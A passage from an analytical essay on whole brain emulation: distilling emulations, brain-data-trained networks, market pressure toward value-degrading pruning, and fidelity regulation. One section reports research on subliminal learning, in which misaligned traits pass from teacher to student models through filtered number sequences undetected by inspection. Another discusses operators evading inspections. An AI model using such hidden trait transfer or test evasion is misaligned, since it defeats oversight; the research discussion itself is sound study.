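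An emulation could supply its student with the activity inside each brain region, which totals tens of billions of spikes per second across the brain, and with behaviour, meaning what the emulated person says and does. Binder thinks distillation could be fast and fairly cheap if the brain divides cleanly into regions whose activity can guide the training. If only behaviour is available, he expects the information to arrive orders of magnitude more slowly.

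That might be very slow. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits per second. At that rate, a year of 16-hour days yields about 26 megabytes, so conveying the 2 petabytes that describe a person's synapses would take roughly 80 million years.

The student wouldn't need all of that, because it could begin as a language model that already knows English and how people generally behave. Training would only have to teach it how the judge differs from other people. Developers could also learn more from her emulation than from a living person, because they could restart it, ask the same question a thousand times and record how often it gave each answer. But the data would contain almost no evidence of convictions she rarely acted on.

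Activity reveals much more, but a student trained on it can score well and still have a serious fault. If the score is the average error over all 86 billion neurons, the student could be completely wrong about 100,000 neurons that matter for compassion and the average would hardly change, because they are about a millionth of the total. Developers could give those neurons extra weight, but only if they already knew which ones they were.

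In a 2021 study of image classifiers, Samuel Stanton and colleagues found that students' predictions often differed noticeably from their teachers', even when the student was large enough to match its teacher exactly. A closer match didn't always make the student more accurate. The mismatch matters little to a company that only wants an accurate classifier, but a distilled judge is meant to decide as the original judge would.

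Training on outputs alone also tends to copy style first. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained open language models to imitate ChatGPT's answers. The models impressed human raters at first, but they closed little of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the imitation data didn't cover well. A distilled copy of a judge might likewise sound right to her friends long before it reasoned as she did.

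### Why seconds are easier to copy than years

An imitator's errors can grow faster than the number of steps it imitates. In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed a student that makes a mistake with probability ε at each step in situations the teacher also met. Over T steps, the expected number of mistakes can be as high as εT², because one mistake may lead to an unfamiliar situation where the student keeps making more. If ε is 0.0001, the limit is 0.01 mistakes over 10 steps but 100 over 1,000 steps.

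That is a worst case, and Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon published a remedy the following year. The student acts, the teacher shows what it would have done in each situation the student reaches, and the student trains on those corrections. Under suitable conditions, mistakes then grow only in proportion to T.

The remedy would work well for a conversation, since developers could show the detailed emulation everything the student had said and ask how it would continue. It would be much harder to apply after a year. The student's beliefs would have changed in response to its experiences, and the detailed emulation could properly correct the student only if it had lived through the same year. Developers couldn't copy the student's new beliefs into the detailed emulation either, unless the parts of the two systems still corresponded.

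Long examples are also expensive. At $80,000 an hour, a million ten-second clips of the judge's emulation would cost about $220 million, while a hundred ten-year lives at human speed would cost about $700 billion. Binder also thinks that running a person through years of experience to produce training data could be a serious wrong in itself.

The long examples would also contain fewer instances of the relevant behavior. The judge might answer ten thousand questions in a year but change her mind about the purpose of prison once in her life. A student could learn her current opinion from a handful of conversations, but to learn how she would revise it, the student would need to see many versions of her do so, under different influences and over several years.

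Binder reaches a similar conclusion. He guesses that developers could distil an emulation's next few seconds of behaviour at a cost that isn't huge compared with making the emulation, but he is much less confident that the distilled model would stay faithful over long periods. He couldn't usefully estimate how much cheaper distillation would make an emulation. The distilled model could keep written notes to make up for missing memory, but the notes wouldn't show whether the events they record would have changed the emulated person.

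### Can a student inherit values nobody mentioned?

A 2025 study by Alex Cloud and colleagues suggests that distillation can transfer more than the training data appears to contain, an effect they call subliminal learning. They instructed a language model to love owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't purely numerical, then trained another copy of the original model on the rest. The trained copy chose owls more than 60% of the time when asked for its favourite animal, up from 12%.

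Harmful traits passed on the same way. The team trained a teacher on insecure computer code, which made it misaligned. They then had it generate numbers and filtered out those with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers.

The judge's honesty might pass to her student in this way even if the training data never tested it, but the effect depends on the teacher and the student having the same starting point. It largely disappeared when Cloud and colleagues used a student built on a different base model. They also proved that, if the two networks start with identical weights, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs will not move the student away from the teacher, and will generally move it closer. A brain and an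 artificial network have no starting weights in common, so the proof doesn't apply to them.

In later work, the effect looks fragile even between language models. Simon Schrodi and colleagues (2025) traced it mainly to a small number of places in the text where teachers with different biases would choose different words or numbers. Ignoring those places during training mostly removed the effect, and paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it.

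Subliminal learning may therefore be more of a risk to a distilled emulation than a help. Developers who don't have enough recordings, which are expensive, might fill the gaps with text from a language model. If the student began as a copy of that model, it could pick up the model's hidden traits along with the judge's opinions, and developers who searched the text for anything objectionable might find nothing.

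### Networks trained on brain recordings

*Large Language Models Suggest a Path to Ems*, a forum post, proposes skipping the detailed emulation and training a roughly brain-shaped network on recordings from implants in living brains. This might produce a humanlike AI sooner than scanning and simulating every neuron. The post argues that the success of language models shows that an artificial network can imitate human thought without being built like a brain.

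*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault et al., 2024) sets out a broader programme that includes fine-tuning AI systems on brain data, so that they learn something about how people process information as well as what they say. The hope is that these systems would behave sensibly in unfamiliar situations, as people often do.

Some experiments on vision support this. In 2019 Zhe Li and colleagues recorded from the visual cortex of mice as they looked at pictures. They then trained an image-recognition network with a penalty whenever its measure of how similar two pictures were differed from how similar the mice's neural responses to them were. The network became better at recognising noisy images and images altered to cause mistakes. Joel Dapello and colleagues later found similar benefits with recordings from macaque monkeys, and their networks' mistakes also became more like those of people.

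Larger datasets have produced better models of the brain itself. Eric Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the activity of mouse visual cortex as the animals watched videos. The network could predict responses in new mice with little extra training, and responses to kinds of images it hadn't been trained on. The parameters it learned for each neuron also helped to predict the neuron's cell type and connections, although the training data included no anatomy. Training on activity can recover some of the brain's structure, but this model covers only vision, on a timescale of seconds, and leaves out learning.

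A model trained only on human behaviour resembles a human mind less convincingly. A team led by Marcel Binz fine-tuned a language model on more than 10 million choices that 60,000 people had made in psychology experiments. The result, Centaur (2025), predicted new participants' choices better than established psychological models in almost every experiment. Fine-tuning also made the model's internal activity better at predicting human brain scans. But Centaur had not acquired human memory limits. When critics gave it a test in which people typically recall about seven digits, it recalled as many as 256.

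None of these experiments measured values. Artem Karpov and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test, fine-tuning several language models on brain scans of people making moral judgements, on written moral judgements, or on both. They measured how well the models' internal activity predicted the scans and how well the models did on an ethics test. Fine-tuning didn't significantly improve the match with the brain. The models were small and old even then, and each point in a brain scan averages over a huge number of neurons, so better data might give a different result. For now, there is fair evidence that brain data can make an AI's vision more robust, but almost none that it can give an AI human values.

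Some supporters hope that emulations well short of a complete person could still be useful. They expect non-invasive recordings, perhaps by ultrasound, to produce networks that behave like a particular human for about thirty seconds, and suggest combining many of them into an organisation that divides a large problem into tiny steps. But it isn't clear what these networks could do that a language model running for much longer couldn't.

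### Would brain-like AI arrive first?

Systems like these are close to neuromorphic, or brain-inspired, AI. Nick Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a push for emulation might produce neuromorphic AI instead. Carl Shulman raised the same worry in a forum comment, citing Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Many AI safety researchers in the early 2010s wanted emulations to arrive before AGI, but some expected the neuroscience to produce a different kind of AI first. A neuromorphic AI would have no human upbringing and might have nothing like human emotions, so it would lack the features that make emulation attractive.

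80,000 Hours lists this as a reason for caution but also gives a counterargument. If scanning and computing power are the main obstacles to emulation, a project could succeed by copying the brain without learning much about how it works, which would leave AI developers less to borrow. The counterargument assumes that scanning is the harder problem, but working out the update rules is probably harder, and a project that did so would know a great deal about how brains learn.

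Some advocates of emulation want AI to benefit from the research. Schons describes brain emulations as a tool for studying computational solutions found in nature so that people can use them elsewhere. People who worry about neuromorphic AI see this reuse as the danger.

Early image-recognition networks borrowed their layered design from studies of the visual cortex, and DeepMind's game-playing systems of the 2010s replayed past experience partly because the hippocampus does. But the methods behind today's language models owe little to recent neuroscience. Binder estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would bring AGI forward by only about a day, even on generous assumptions. This rough figure averages over many possible results, including a small chance that someone finds a much better learning algorithm.

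### Capable before faithful?

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has worked on the mathematics of AI alignment, has recently made a stronger version of the argument. He would welcome a true human emulation, but he expects any project that could produce one to produce partial emulations first. By his definition, a partial emulation is anything that reproduces some of what makes human brains powerful, which could be a model of a whole brain region or of a single neuron that stays accurate over long periods. He thinks solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would do harm, and that a project is much more likely to stop in that range than to finish.

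The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Emulation requires many separate advances, some much harder than others, so progress will be gradual.
2. It takes only some of those advances to make a system more capable, but nearly all of them to make it reliably human.
3. AI developers can take the parts that work and use ordinary training to fill in the rest.
4. The result is a more capable AI without human values, some time before anyone has a faithful emulation.

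The second step is the most important, and it depends on usefulness being easier to train for than likeness to a human. Benson-Tilsen gives the example of a mouse emulation, which its makers might regard as a harmless step towards a human emulation. Even if the mouse emulation itself were harmless, someone else could enlarge its simulated cortex many times over and train it on whatever they liked.

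He considers two ways around the problem and rejects both. The first is to keep a project secret until it succeeds, but emulation would take many people many years, staff would leave, and competitors benefit even from learning that something is possible. The second is to copy the brain without understanding it. He thinks this would fail in practice because researchers would need partial models to test their methods, and tools that can copy a whole brain can also copy useful parts of it.

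Benson-Tilsen argues that a leak could matter even though AI companies are making rapid progress anyway, because the usual case for emulation assumes an emulated person could do something important that AI can't yet do. If so, the research must at some point put that ability into a computer, where AI developers could take it. If the emulation has no such ability, a leak is harmless, but the emulation is also much less useful. This is a good argument against people who want emulated researchers to outperform AI. It is weaker against people who want an emulation only for its trustworthiness, since that needn't involve any new ability.

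Another objection is that a complete record of a brain might be as hard to interpret as language models, which haven't given researchers a theory of intelligence despite full access to them. However, developers can make a trained network larger or combine it with other software without understanding it, and they might be able to do the same with a piece of simulated cortex.

Steven Byrnes agrees with Benson-Tilsen about organisations that set out to build a true human emulation. He disagrees mainly about connectomics, the mapping of neural wiring, and several of his points also apply to partial emulations.

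Byrnes argues that emulating a brain without understanding it is impractical. He says that even the fastest modern computer can't run the 1972 video game *Pong* in real time if it has to simulate the individual transistors, although any cheap device can run the game's logic. He expects the same of brains, so someone would have to work out the cortex's learning algorithm before brain-like AI became practical. The comparison is useful but not conclusive, because Binder's estimates suggest that a neuron-level emulation could run in real time on tens of thousands of processors, provided the simplified neuron models are good enough.

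Byrnes also thinks a low-fidelity emulation is worrying only if it can work out things nobody has worked out before. A snapshot of a cortex might reveal what an animal knows, but language models already apply existing knowledge very well. The danger comes from how a brain discovers something new, and a wiring map shows little of that. Researchers have studied small pieces of mouse cortex for decades, so he doubts that mapping the rest would add much. He expects the map to be far more useful for finding the cells behind innate drives, which AI developers don't need in order to build capable AI.

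Benson-Tilsen answers that an emulation project would map the whole brain, including the cortex, and that funders have a bad record of telling safe AI research from harmful research. He says he is less sure about projects limited to connectomics. Byrnes's sharp distinction between applying knowledge and discovering it has also become harder to defend as language models contribute more to research. A copy with no new abilities could still do harm if someone relied on it, for example by asking a distilled copy of a judge to decide real cases.

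Still, Byrnes's test is useful for judging distilled emulations. A frozen copy that only repeats what the judge would have said last year adds little to what AI can already do, and its developers can compare it with her. A copy that keeps learning could make discoveries of its own, but if it learns by an artificial rule, her past conduct is little evidence of what it will come to want.

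## Would competition force simplified emulations into use, and could rules prevent it?

Simplified emulations can do harm only if someone puts them to work. A careful developer who suspected that pruning had changed an emulation's values could refuse to release it, but a less careful rival might release a similar one. Nobody has sold an emulation's labour, so the evidence on what would happen comes from economic theory, cost estimates and comparisons with other industries.

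The case for expecting the less careful rival to win has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Customers pay for the work an emulation does.
2. They can't easily observe its values.
3. Simplifying an emulation cuts its cost by more than it cuts its output.
4. Nobody enforces a minimum level of fidelity.
5. So less faithful emulations undercut more faithful ones and take over most of the work.

Nobody in this story has to want an emulation with worse values. The values could deteriorate simply because nobody pays to keep them.

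### How hidden faults drive out good products

The economist George Akerlof described the mechanism behind the second premise in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Sellers of used cars know which ones are faulty, but buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that suits a car of average quality. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price. As they withdraw, average quality falls, buyers offer less, and more of the better cars leave the market.

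Suppose one firm rents out an unpruned emulation of the retired judge, which costs $80,000 an hour to run, and another rents out a heavily pruned version, which costs $20,000. A customer who could tell them apart would pay up to $100,000 an hour for the first and $30,000 for the second, so both firms could make a profit.

If customers can't tell a faithful emulation from a pruned one and think each is equally likely, they will offer at most $65,000. The first firm would lose $15,000 an hour at that price, so it closes or starts pruning. Customers eventually realise that only pruned emulations are left and offer $30,000. The second firm still makes money, but nobody can hire the faithful judge, even though some customers would pay what she costs.

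The first firm could survive if customers believed that at least five in seven emulations were faithful, because the average offer would then reach $80,000. But at that price a pruned emulation would earn $60,000 an hour in profit, so every honest firm would have a strong reason to start pruning.

Unlike a used-car seller, a developer may not know whether pruning has changed the judge's values, because tests can miss such changes, so it could sell a damaged emulation in good faith. But it does know whether it pruned her, and customers or regulators could demand that information even if nobody can say what the pruning did.

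### Does competition select against human interests?

Nick Bostrom made a broader version of the argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), which says that unguided competition could eliminate everything people care about while intelligence and technology keep advancing. In one of his scenarios, uploaded people replace more and more of their mental functions with efficient standard modules, until no one is left whose welfare matters. In another, minds that spend time on humour, love, games and art lose out to minds that only work.

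Small differences could be enough if they persist. If 1% of emulations were pruned, and their numbers doubled every year relative to the rest, they would be the majority within seven years.

*Technology will destroy human nature*, a 2012 blog post, extends Bostrom's argument with a comparison to "Spiegelman's monsters". In the 1960s the biologist Sol Spiegelman let a virus's genetic material copy itself in test tubes that supplied everything it needed, repeatedly moving some of it to a fresh tube. By the 74th transfer it had lost 83% of its length and copied itself much faster, but it could no longer infect a cell. The post warns that AI systems without the burden of respecting human life and property might win in a similar way. The comparison fits pruning quite well, except that the virus lost only what was useless in a test tube, whereas an emulation's compassion might be useful at work.

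Robin Hanson imagines a competitive economy of emulations and thinks much of human nature would be useful in it. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, explains in *Book Review* (2016) why this economy would be so harsh. A company that needs a thousand programmers could copy one excellent programmer a thousand times, so wages would fall until they barely covered the rent on the hardware. An emulation that needed four times as much hardware as its competitors couldn't pay its rent from those wages.

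Alexander expects employers to strip out whatever doesn't help with the job. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson quotes Alexander's prediction that emulations would be "lobotomized and drugged until they become effectively inhuman". He replies that human habits evolved because they helped in earlier competition, so employers would do better to repair and reuse them than to throw them out. He argues that workers who take breaks get more done, wandering minds notice hidden problems, and love and sex help people form working relationships. He can't see thoughtless workers being the most productive in the early years of such an economy, but he offers no assurances about the long term.

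Hanson's argument is a good answer to the fear that employers would deliberately cut out everything except the ability to work. It is much less reassuring about losses that don't show up at work. An employer would soon notice that an emulation had stopped thinking ahead, but perhaps not that it had stopped feeling guilty. Koenigs's patients show that a person can lose much of their guilt and keep a high IQ. Some scruples also cost employers money. Hanson's argument applies only to the traits that make people productive, and trustworthiness depends on other traits too.

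A commenter below Hanson's post sees no reason for a company to reject an emulation that does the same work with 10% less computing. For the unpruned judge, 10% is $8,000 an hour, or about $70 million a year if she runs continuously. The commenter adds that researchers who found such a saving could license it to a whole industry. Many people would therefore look for savings, but few of them would be paid to study how those savings affected an emulated person's character.

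### Buyers who care and workers who refuse

A customer who hires the judge at these prices probably wants her in particular, whereas the first premise treats an emulation as a supply of labour. Companies and governments already pay more for people they trust. A firm that rented out emulations for many years would also have a reputation to protect, and Akerlof pointed to brand names, guarantees and licences as ways to keep good products on the market.

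Reputation works best when customers discover the faults. A restaurant that poisons people loses business within days, but an emulation might take two years to develop a compulsion, or might give a strange answer only in a rare dilemma. The firm might have sold thousands of hours of the emulation's time before the fault appeared.

A worse problem with relying on customers is that an emulation's faults may hurt somebody other than the buyer. If pruning made the judge more willing to help her employer deceive a regulator, the employer might regard that as an improvement. Giving customers better information wouldn't help in that case, because they would use it to choose the less scrupulous version.

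The third premise looks fairly safe on cost alone. The pruned judge costs $20,000 an hour instead of $80,000, so she is cheaper per case as long as she gets through more than a quarter as many cases as the unpruned judge. Her advantage shrinks if both run at their top speeds, which on the earlier assumptions are about seven times human speed for the unpruned emulation and three for the pruned one. An hour of thought would then cost about $11,400 unpruned and $6,700 pruned, so the pruned judge would have to do at least 58% as much work per hour of thought to stay cheaper. Changes in values could easily reduce her output that much if they made her compulsive or impossible to work with, but competition would favour changes that don't affect output.

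Emulated people might also refuse to let anyone simplify them. The judge could agree to the scan only on condition that nobody prunes her, or stop working if somebody does. Her refusal would matter to customers who wanted only her.

For ordinary jobs, refusal would achieve much less, because an employer who can copy workers needs very few volunteers. If 99 out of 100 excellent programmers refused, a company could copy the other one a thousand times. Alexander describes the same kind of selection for willingness to be deleted. He says some people won't mind ending a copy of themselves after a short task, and those who do mind will fall behind economically.

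Linssen and Koene imagine a different market, in which the customer is the emulated person, who pays an operator to run them. This customer has a strong reason to care about fidelity, because their own memory and character are at stake. Linssen and Koene hope operators would compete to offer the highest fidelity at the lowest cost, which would lower prices for everyone.

That hope depends on customers being able to compare fidelity. Speed would be much easier to compare, and Linssen and Koene name it as one of the most obvious features for operators to compete on. A customer whose emulation had a subtle fault might also feel normal. Even a customer who noticed the fault might be unable to switch operators, because an emulation built for one operator's specialised hardware could be hard to move to another's.

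### Cheaper AI might leave emulations without customers

The economy Hanson describes depends on emulations being cheap. He told The Jim Rutt Show that they would take people's jobs once they cost less than human workers, and he stated the same condition on Fox Business' *Rule Breaker Investing*. Binder's central estimate is that an hour of an emulation's thought would cost 40 to 200 times as much as an hour of a senior knowledge worker's time.

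Binder's deeper objection is that emulations would also have to compete with AI, and he expects AGI to arrive first. A current AI model can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, while an emulated person would need several hours and cost about a million times as much. The 20,000 processors that run one emulation in his central case could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. Binder admits that the tasks aren't perfectly comparable, but only a very large error would close gaps of this size.

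Distillation might narrow the gap with ordinary AI, but Binder doubts that it would make emulations competitive. Evolution had to build brains from slow chemical parts, and much of a brain's computation has nothing to do with abstract thought. A distilled emulation that faithfully reproduced how a person thinks would inherit many of these inefficiencies, and a developer who removed them all would end up with an ordinary AI that could have been built more directly.

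If Binder is right, customers who only wanted work done would buy AI, so competition for that work wouldn't lead to simplified emulations. The remaining customers for emulations would be those who wanted a person. They would have less reason to accept a simplified version, so AI might protect the fidelity of the few emulations that people used.

This seems to be the best reply to the argument from competition, at least for an open market. According to Alexander's *Book Review*, Hanson's scenario assumes that AI is too hard to arrive in time to matter. That looks much less likely now than in 2016. But the reply also undermines the hope that emulations would replace trained AI because they were safer, since it implies that people would mostly rely on trained AI, however trustworthy emulations were.

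### Pressure without an open market

Binder thinks emulations are most likely to matter if the world recognises the danger of advanced AI and agrees to a moratorium on further development. He gives about a 1% chance that this happens and that copies of trusted people also turn out to be useful. He puts the second condition at about 10%, which implies roughly 10% for the moratorium. These are guesses, but the case is worth taking seriously because a moratorium would remove the competition from advanced AI that protects emulations from price pressure.

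Customers who wanted cheap, fast thinking would now have to get it from emulated people. Suppose two rival countries each had a million H100-equivalents, 1% of the worldwide total in the forecast Binder uses for the end of 2027. Each could run 25 unpruned emulations or 100 heavily pruned ones. If one country pruned, the other might feel it had to follow, even if both would prefer that neither pruned.

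The risk that the moratorium will collapse would also put pressure on developers to hurry. Binder assumes that the moratorium has a constant chance of collapse and that building an emulation takes a year once AGI is available to help. If the moratorium lasts a year on average, it has a 37% chance of surviving until the emulation is ready. Adding a year of tests for slow changes in values would cut that to 14%. A project leader who believed that emulations were the best hope of a safe transition might therefore skip the tests.

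The moratorium would also create a loophole if it banned new AI but allowed emulations, because a company could train a network on brain recordings and call it a distilled emulation. To tell which systems were banned, enforcers would need a fidelity standard. They would have to decide how much of a person's brain an emulation must preserve, including whether it may learn by an artificial rule.

Even an organisation with no competitors could be tempted to use simplified emulations. A safety institute with $1 billion a year could buy 12,500 hours of the unpruned judge's time or 50,000 hours of the pruned judge's. If it had thousands of AI plans to review, its managers would find the pruned judge attractive. They would probably do better to rank the plans by risk and give the most dangerous ones to the unpruned judge, since an unreliable reviewer could approve one of those.

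Some uses would need so few emulations that cost might hardly matter. A panel of three unpruned emulations that had to approve an AI system's most important actions would cost $480 million a year if each worked 2,000 hours. That is very little compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies spend on AI. But Binder prefers living officials with AI tools, who would cost a few hundred dollars an hour and would carry no risk that a scan had changed their values. The emulated panel would be worth the money mainly if decisions came too fast for living people, and Binder expects emulations to be only about five times faster.

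The plan in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* to run emulated alignment researchers at high speed could also begin with a few emulations. But high speeds require simpler neuron models, so the plan would create pressure to simplify even with unlimited funding.

AI developers could also study an emulation as a reference for human values while designing other systems. A thousand hours with the unpruned judge would cost $80 million. Developers would have little reason to use a pruned version, since pruning her would defeat the purpose, but Binder doubts that anyone needs such a reference. Researchers can already interview and experiment on living people without killing them, and the reference would probably arrive too late to influence the important decisions. It would be most valuable for showing what people would believe after many years of reflection, but Binder points out that this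 is also the hardest behaviour to emulate, speed up or check.

### What fidelity rules would cost

Linssen and Koene propose laws that set a minimum acceptable fidelity, along with protection against viruses and rules about backups. They compare these protections to human rights. They worry that operators would sell emulation in tiers, like mobile phone contracts, and that people who could afford only the cheapest tier would have to live with mental impairments. People in the top tiers would think faster and earn more, so the gap would keep growing.

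A legislature could base the minimum standard on test scores or on a list of parts that the emulation must contain. Test scores come closer to what people care about, but they would miss some changes in values. A list of parts would be cruder but much easier to enforce. It might require every synapse found in the scan, working plasticity, and a certain number of compartments per neuron.

Checking for pruning could take very little work. An inspector could choose 100 synapses at random from a sealed record of the scan and look for them in the running emulation. If the operator had deleted a tenth of all synapses, the chance of finding all 100 would be about 1 in 38,000. The inspector would have to do this soon after the emulation started, because an emulation that learns will lose some synapses naturally. Passing the check would show only that the operator hadn't pruned synapses, and the emulation's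 values might still be wrong for other reasons.

Operators might restore the missing synapses just for the inspection. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. An emulation's operator could do something similar. Linssen and Koene note that software could replace one type of simulated neuron with one that needs less computation while the emulation runs, region by region and according to demand. Inspectors would therefore need permanent access to the hardware and the right to arrive without warning.

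Companies would be strongly tempted to cheat, because pruning saves $60,000 an hour, or about $526 million a year for one emulation that runs continuously. If inspectors caught one cheat in ten each year, the fine would have to exceed $5 billion to make cheating unprofitable on average. Few companies could pay that for each emulation, so a regulator would probably need the power to shut companies down.

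Linssen and Koene also recommend making operators liable for harm, but this would help less than it might seem. An operator with a 1% chance each year of facing a $10 billion claim would expect to lose $100 million a year, much less than it saved by pruning. It would also be hard to prove in court that the missing synapses caused a particular bad decision.

A national regulator could enforce such rules only at home. If unpruned emulations cost four times as much to run, companies could move the work to a country without the rules. Bostrom concluded in 2004 that, under some conditions, only a globally coordinated policy could stop competition from eliminating human interests. Governments have occasionally coordinated in this way. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 largely ended the use of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, helped by the fact that there were few producers and substitutes were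 available. Regulators of early emulations would also have few sites to watch, because each emulation would need tens of thousands of processors and few buildings in the world could hold that many. Enforcement would become harder as hardware improved and smaller data centres could run an emulation.

A minimum standard could also hurt the people it is meant to protect. If the cheapest legal emulation costs $80,000 an hour, someone with $20,000 doesn't run at all. Linssen and Koene suggest giving emulated people ownership of their hardware, but 40,000 processors at roughly $25,000 each would cost about $1 billion.

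Running for part of the day would be a better compromise. The person with $20,000 an hour to spend could run unpruned for six hours a day and pause for the other eighteen. A paused emulation could move to ordinary cloud storage. At the price Binder uses, storing 3.5 petabytes would cost about $70,000 a month, which is less than the cost of running for one hour. The person would live more slowly but remain the same person. An employer could cut costs the same way, though it would get only a quarter of the hours.

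A preserved detailed copy could check the work of a pruned one, just as an unedited emulation could check its edited copies. If it reviewed cases at the same rate of one in twenty, and reviewing took as long as deciding, the cost would rise from $20,000 to $24,000 an hour. That is still 70% less than using the unpruned judge for everything, so employers might accept a rule requiring these checks more readily than a ban on pruning.

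It would catch faults slowly, though. If the pruned judge makes 100 decisions a day and one in a thousand is seriously wrong, the auditor would see a bad decision only about every 200 days, by which time the pruned judge would have made about twenty. Reviewing mainly the riskiest cases would help. The auditor would also share any fault that came from the original scan or the neuron models, and she might be lenient towards someone she regarded as herself, so at least one reviewer should be a different person.

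The operator shouldn't control the auditor, because the operator could quietly prune her too. A court or regulator could keep the detailed copy, charge operators for her time and choose which cases she examines. It would also have to look after her welfare, since she would be a person whose whole job was to look for signs of damage in copies of herself.

Requiring developers to **take implementation savings first** would be the easiest rule to follow, because they want faster software and better memory anyway. A regulator could refuse to approve any pruning until a developer showed that it had run out of safer savings. Governments could make this easier by funding shared simulation software. A team of 100 engineers at $200,000 each would cost $20 million a year, the same as running one unpruned emulation for 250 hours.

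This rule would only postpone the decision about pruning, because a pruned emulation will always need less memory than an unpruned one. The delay could still be worthwhile. If hardware became a hundred times cheaper, the extra cost of the unpruned judge would fall from $60,000 an hour to $600, and a customer who valued her integrity at $1,000 an hour would no longer have reason to prune her. A customer who cared only about the cost per case would still choose the pruned version, so the regulator would have to keep the rule as long as such customers could hire her.
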